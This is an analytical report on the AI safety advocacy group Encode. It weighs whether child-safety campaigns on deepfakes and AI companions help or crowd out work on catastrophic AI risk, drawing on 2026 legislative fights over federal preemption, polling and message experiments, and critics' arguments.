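In March 2026, the White House published a four-page framework for federal AI legislation, asking Congress to override state laws and require AI services to reduce minors' risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework contained nothing on bioweapons, loss of control or reporting by frontier developers, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*, which described it as an attempt to split the people who had become worried about AI. House Republican leaders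 supported the framework. Two days before its release, Blackburn had published a rival draft that included reporting rules for frontier developers.

In June the administration made Encode's partners a more tempting offer. It would support several children's online safety bills if Congress also preempted some state AI laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports that officials met conservative groups such as the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, as well as RAINN. The National Center and RAINN had signed the letter against the moratorium a year earlier. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, was now negotiating for the Senate. Her package included the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness.

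This was a serious test of the alliance, because child-safety groups could have got much of what they wanted while Encode got nothing on catastrophic risk. Some were willing to bargain. Loesel (2026) writes in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* that groups at the meeting pushed to add the GUARD Act, the proposed ban on AI companions for minors, to the deal. Loesel, of the free-market James Madison Institute, opposed the deal because he thought the children's bills would restrict speech. But Axios reported in *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* that children's advocates were uncomfortable with overriding state laws. The White House was also divided over how many laws to override, and the House and Senate disagreed about the children's bills.

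It is unclear how much Encode would have lost. Blackburn's office said the deal would preempt only state laws on the subjects it covered, which might have left SB 53 in force. The negotiators did not publish a text that could settle this.

The House passed its own package of children's bills by a large majority on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then approved four competing proposals and that some senators called the House package "toothless". In an August letter, EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), Common Sense Media and other groups backed a bill on children's privacy and chatbots, partly because it let states pass stronger protections.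 This suggests that Common Sense Media, one of Encode's closest partners, still wanted to keep state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered almost the opposite trade. Their draft Great American AI Act, published on 4 June, had strong rules for frontier AI but no comparable protections for children. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of licensing outside auditors. For three years, the draft would also have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI models, as Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something*.

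Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works on catastrophic risk, called this the best federal framework yet for frontier AI. He thought federal audits could work better than those in Illinois, where companies choose and pay their auditors and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. Auditors there might compete to be lenient. But he concluded that the draft would do more harm than good because it would block too many state laws.

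He expected courts to apply the ban to any law that companies could obey only by changing how they train their models. Those laws would almost certainly include a Texas ban on developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, and might include Idaho's law on chatbot safety for children. Bullock thought it made no political sense to give up popular child-safety laws for a bill that did nothing for children.

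Many groups rejected the draft. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which organised the deepfake letter with Encode, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements did not discuss what the draft would do for safety, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He saw this as an example of safety groups attacking a bill that would have advanced their cause, though he admitted the bill was unlikely to pass anyway.

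Bullock's account casts doubt on Leicht's claim that the alliance would never accept such a trade. Bullock thought most safety groups, and child-safety advocates too, would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the states' laws on catastrophic risk. If he is right, child-safety groups objected because they might lose their own laws, and a narrower bill could remove the objection.

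In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set a national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's stated aim is close to the exchange that Bullock recommended. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who report at least every six months. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

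Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) softened its position but did not endorse the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Another group, Secure AI Now, called the bill imperfect but "the strongest federal frontier bill to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

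This seems to support Encode's theory more than Leicht's. Safety groups and their allies refused a deal, and within two months the sponsors proposed another that ARI considered an improvement. But the sponsors had published the first version to get comments, so they might have changed it without the advertisements. Encode demands a "robust federal standard", but its public statement of its values doesn't mention either bill, so it is unclear which terms it would accept.

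By September, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would let the government block the release of unsafe models and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, but it would also override state laws. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act and had both appeared at Encode's event on deepfakes. Encode may have gained useful contacts from its deepfake campaign, but there is no evidence that it led the senators to take up catastrophic risk.

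The dispute over preemption continued at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on the legal case for state laws. As of early December, Congress has passed neither a general ban on state AI laws nor a federal law on frontier AI. Like DEFIANCE, the pending bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends.

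## Does the focus on children draw attention and law away from catastrophic risk?

There is little sign of this so far. Encode has done more on catastrophic risk since it took up child safety, and no study has found that worrying about children makes people worry less about catastrophe. The better objection is that many laws that protect children would do nothing about bioweapons or loss of control.

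### Which rules help with both

Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, told Transformer that AI companies should have to show that a product is safe before children use it. He compared AI models to car seats, which manufacturers have to test and can't sell if they would let a child fly through the window. He therefore preferred the original version of California's AB 1064, which included audits.

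Testing of this kind could also reduce catastrophic risk. A company that has to look for ways its chatbot could harm a child needs people who try to make the model misbehave, and a manager who can delay the release if they succeed. It could use the same process to check whether the model would help someone make a bioweapon. Legislators can also extend audits and transparency rules to cover catastrophic risk. Once a state can send auditors into a company, legislators can expand what they check.

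The overlap is limited, though. Knowing how teenagers talk about self-harm doesn't qualify a tester to judge whether a model's advice about viruses is dangerous. The car-seat rule would also cover only products that children use. Revanur told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that the public could not use the most capable models in existence. SB 53 covers those models, but the car-seat rule would not.

Other child-safety rules have no bearing on catastrophic risk. An age check keeps children away from a model without changing it. A limit on companions changes how a chatbot talks to children, and the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act begins only after someone has published an image. Encode's deepfake bills and its complaint about Replika are similar, so most of its child-safety work doesn't directly reduce catastrophic risk. The Utah bill was an exception because it called for the same developers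 to plan for both child safety and catastrophic risk.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is glad that legislators take child safety seriously but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies that cover harm to children among other risks. He and Weiss both want companies to test their models, but he would start with the company and everything it builds, while Weiss would start with children's products and expects everyone else to benefit.

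### Do narrow laws use up the momentum?

Leicht thinks narrow child-safety laws are both incomplete and counterproductive. Children get around them by lying about their age or borrowing an adult's account. When Britain's Online Safety Act came into force, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply. Some users move to less careful services, as happened when Louisiana restricted access to pornography. If a child then comes to harm, the company can say that its system worked and that the child or the parents got around it.

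Companies therefore have a reason to welcome such laws. After a teenager's suicide put ChatGPT in the news in 2025, OpenAI promised to detect users' ages and introduced parental controls. Leicht expected companies to push for laws requiring similar measures, which would let legislators feel they had responded and let public anger fade before anyone wrote rules for frontier AI.

He wanted legislators to use that anger to ask how suggestible people of any age should deal with a very persuasive machine. He suggested licensing private organisations to work out how companies should meet the government's safety goals. But he recommended this mainly for near-term harms, so even this broader solution would leave much of the work on catastrophic risk undone.

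Leicht's prediction has not come true in the states so far. Legislators in California and New York have passed bills on frontier AI and on companions, so they evidently had time for both. But the frontier law came first in each state, so neither case shows what happens when a narrow law for children passes before a frontier law.

Congress did start with a narrow law, TAKE IT DOWN, and has not yet passed one on frontier AI, but the fight over preemption explains that better than a loss of interest does. Elsewhere in government, work on the two subjects can proceed at the same time. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in one week of October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors, while the White House's new AI task force commissioned a report on risks including biosecurity and control of models.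 The two groups had different jobs, and neither had to neglect its work for the other's.

Revanur has made a point that helps Leicht's case, although she was not talking about children. She told 80,000 Hours that the federal government responds to crises and then fixates on the kind it has just had. Her example was Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, which got officials thinking about cyberattacks while easy steps to prepare for biological threats were not taken. If she is right, a teenager's death might lead Congress to regulate chatbots and not much else.

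### What moves the public

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for talking about children. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling, so they couldn't call everything important.

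Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. The three messages about children had the most consistent results, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they seldom connected the problem with politics. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, this was true of every demographic group, but in the results it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

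Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Bioweapons are a large part of what Encode means by catastrophe, so an advocate who finds extinction too abstract for an audience can talk about weapons instead of switching to children. Weapons are more concrete, and they are also one of the dangers that frontier laws address.

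In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about a friendship. Yet people ranked AI itself well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They seem to care about AI mostly when it affects something they already worry about.

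Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about familiar harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Neither survey tested this. Their closest evidence is search data showing that people hardly ever searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. These stories clearly got people interested in regulating AI, but someone who searches for it after reading about a teenager's suicide may want parental controls and have no view on bioweapons.

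A British trial gave similar results for extinction. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* had proposed message experiments in Britain and the United States, and in March 2026 the group reported on 3,467 British adults who were randomly assigned to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The trial also measured action, and over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. But it had no message about children and companions, and the middle score for jobs suggests that the American ranking may not hold elsewhere.

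### Does one worry crowd out another?

The best-known experiments on distraction tested the opposite claim, that talk of extinction makes people forget present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either about existential risk, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing.

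Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

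*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses this result to argue that one worry about AI usually adds to another. That is plausible, but Hoes and Gilardi did not establish that worry about present harms adds to worry about catastrophe. Their article analyses only the effects of the existential headlines. One of their groups read only about present harms, so anyone could use their published data to test whether such stories reduce concern about catastrophe. Even that test would not be specific to children, because the headlines were about present harms in general.

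Public opinion is also only part of the question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. None of these studies followed people over time, so they cannot show whether a parent who joins a campaign about companions later supports audits for frontier models. Nor did they measure how legislators spend their time.

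Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode looks for candidates who would be champions on catastrophic risk and also have ambitious plans on child safety and jobs, and that this combination has been hard to find. This is weak evidence that concern for children doesn't naturally lead to concern about catastrophe, since such candidates should otherwise be fairly common by now. Some candidates have begun to mention loss of control in their platforms, but the public messages that have caught on are mostly about everyday concerns.

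### The case for naming extinction

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to search for a better opening subject. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most legislators have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. In his experience, they care once told, and the hard part is getting their attention and explaining the danger. Alfour devised the current campaign of ControlAI, a group that asks legislators to support binding rules on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Experts had warned him that politicians would not listen, and some suggested focusing on "current issues" instead.

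By his account, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign. He also credits it with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. A skeptical commenter on the essay counted 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the supporters, looked up five of them and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The signatures show that talk of extinction doesn't deter legislators, but they don't show that many would take political risks over it.

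Some evidence suggests that candour also persuades the public, at least when people have time to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book event with a talk and a discussion of extinction risk. The audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. The audience was hardly typical of the public, since its members had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already 50% before the event.

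The Effective Altruism Forum post that compared PauseAI's protest with a petition against a data centre argues instead that concern for children could lead the public towards catastrophic risk. Its author praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians but thinks that talking about extinction is the wrong way to build mass pressure. He argues that a parent who starts by asking about companions may come to see why nobody can make these systems reliably safe. He points to Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death after seeing harmful material on Instagram helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended to new harms. The Act shows that a child-safety law can be extended, but the additions cover more kinds of online abuse, which are very different from loss of control over AI.

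These two positions conflict less than they seem to. An advocate could reasonably talk about extinction when briefing a legislator, who will hear a whole argument, and about children in a petition, which someone scrolling past will look at for a few seconds.

Alfour's other argument is moral, and harder to reconcile with that compromise. He thinks people who fear extinction are dishonest if they work on AI policy without making that fear abundantly clear, and he wants them to mention it whenever they talk to politicians. Encode as an organisation meets the first standard, but its staff don't always meet the second, as when Billen promoted the Utah bill without mentioning catastrophe.

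*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a related argument about credibility. It says people would doubt an astronomer's warning about an asteroid if the astronomer then kept tweeting about zoning. The essay is about campaigners' opinions on unrelated subjects such as housing and the Middle East, and it doesn't discuss child-safety campaigns. It also recommends cultivating allies in both parties and giving each side its own reason to care, which is close to how Encode uses child safety. In a reply below the essay, though, the author sharply distinguishes "nasty deepfakes" from something that might end the world.

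The opposing camp thinks such a narrow focus would hurt campaigners. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will write AI laws for whichever constituencies organise, and that safety groups will lose out if they stand apart. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says his main concern is extinction but that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Leicht replies in the same article that a movement that took on every cause would end up dropping extinction, because popular causes, such as child-safety laws, often make poor policy.

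### What ControlAI did with deepfakes

ControlAI has campaigned on both deepfakes and superintelligence. From December 2023 to June 2024 it campaigned to ban deepfakes, including those used for fraud and disinformation. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* now lists this as past work, and its listed achievements include support from 64 British legislators and a coalition mostly of groups outside the field of AI risk. ControlAI began its current campaign, on superintelligence, in March 2025.

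Alfour says ControlAI ran its early campaigns "to get things going funding-wise" and then raised money for longer work on extinction. He also says the results of its traditional methods were unclear. ControlAI signed up about nine legislators a month in both its deepfake and extinction campaigns, so naming extinction doesn't seem to have reduced its support. The comparison is rough because the group had more experience by the second campaign and may have had more staff.

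ControlAI kept its ties with family groups when it stopped campaigning on deepfakes. It signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI, the Institute for Family Studies and Parents RISE!. Encode could also join parents in a general statement without running separate campaigns on the harms they care about most.

In a comment on Alfour's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that ControlAI had mainly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour replied that it was not misleading and that most people find sexual deepfakes abhorrent, whatever they think about extinction. But his remark about funding makes Habryka's suspicion easy to understand.

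The Dossier's "window dressing" charge against the Utah bill was similar. Encode has a better answer than ControlAI had, because it openly pursues both aims. On its home page, Encode warns that AI can "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control". It lists bioweapons first, which a group using children as a cover would be unlikely to do.

Few of the critics discuss Encode itself. Alfour, Brundage, *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* and Leicht's essay on narrow solutions all criticise general habits or policies. Leicht does name the group in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, where he calls it "a great example of an effective organisation" for combining youth advocacy with laws against child sexual abuse material. He thinks small groups with a narrow issue are less likely than a mass movement to drift from their purpose. Encode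 has since given up its youth network and its issues are no longer narrow, so his praise fits it less well now.

### Encode's campaigns year by year

Encode's main public campaigns show that its work on catastrophic risk grew after it took up deepfakes and AI companions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if child safety were crowding that work out.

| Year | Children and sexual deepfakes | Catastrophic risk | Other or mixed |
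|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | No major campaign | No major campaign | Bail algorithms, then surveillance and disinformation |
| 2024 | Letters and petition for the two deepfake bills | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed; federal rule on AI in nuclear launches | *AI 2030* platform |
| 2025 | Replika complaint; map of school deepfakes; TAKE IT DOWN Act | SB 53; RAISE Act | Defeat of the moratorium; OpenAI's conversion |
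| 2026 | No new win listed | Illinois SB 315 | Utah bill; further fights over preemption |

Encode's older website also described testimony in favour of limits on facial recognition and workshops that taught young people in Chicago about AI. Its list of wins now largely omits these subjects and includes more laws on frontier AI. Encode co-sponsored SB 53 in 2025. Its child-safety work was busiest between December 2024 and May 2025, and it has since announced fewer campaigns specifically for children, so if either cause has lost attention, it is probably child safety.

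The table counts campaigns, not the hours spent on them. A press release on companions might take an afternoon, while negotiating SB 53 took months. The move to professional staff may also have let Encode do more work of every kind. Its frontier work could have grown faster if nobody had worked on deepfakes. But the people who negotiate frontier bills are mostly lawyers and policy specialists, and a petition against deepfakes would not have taken much of their time.
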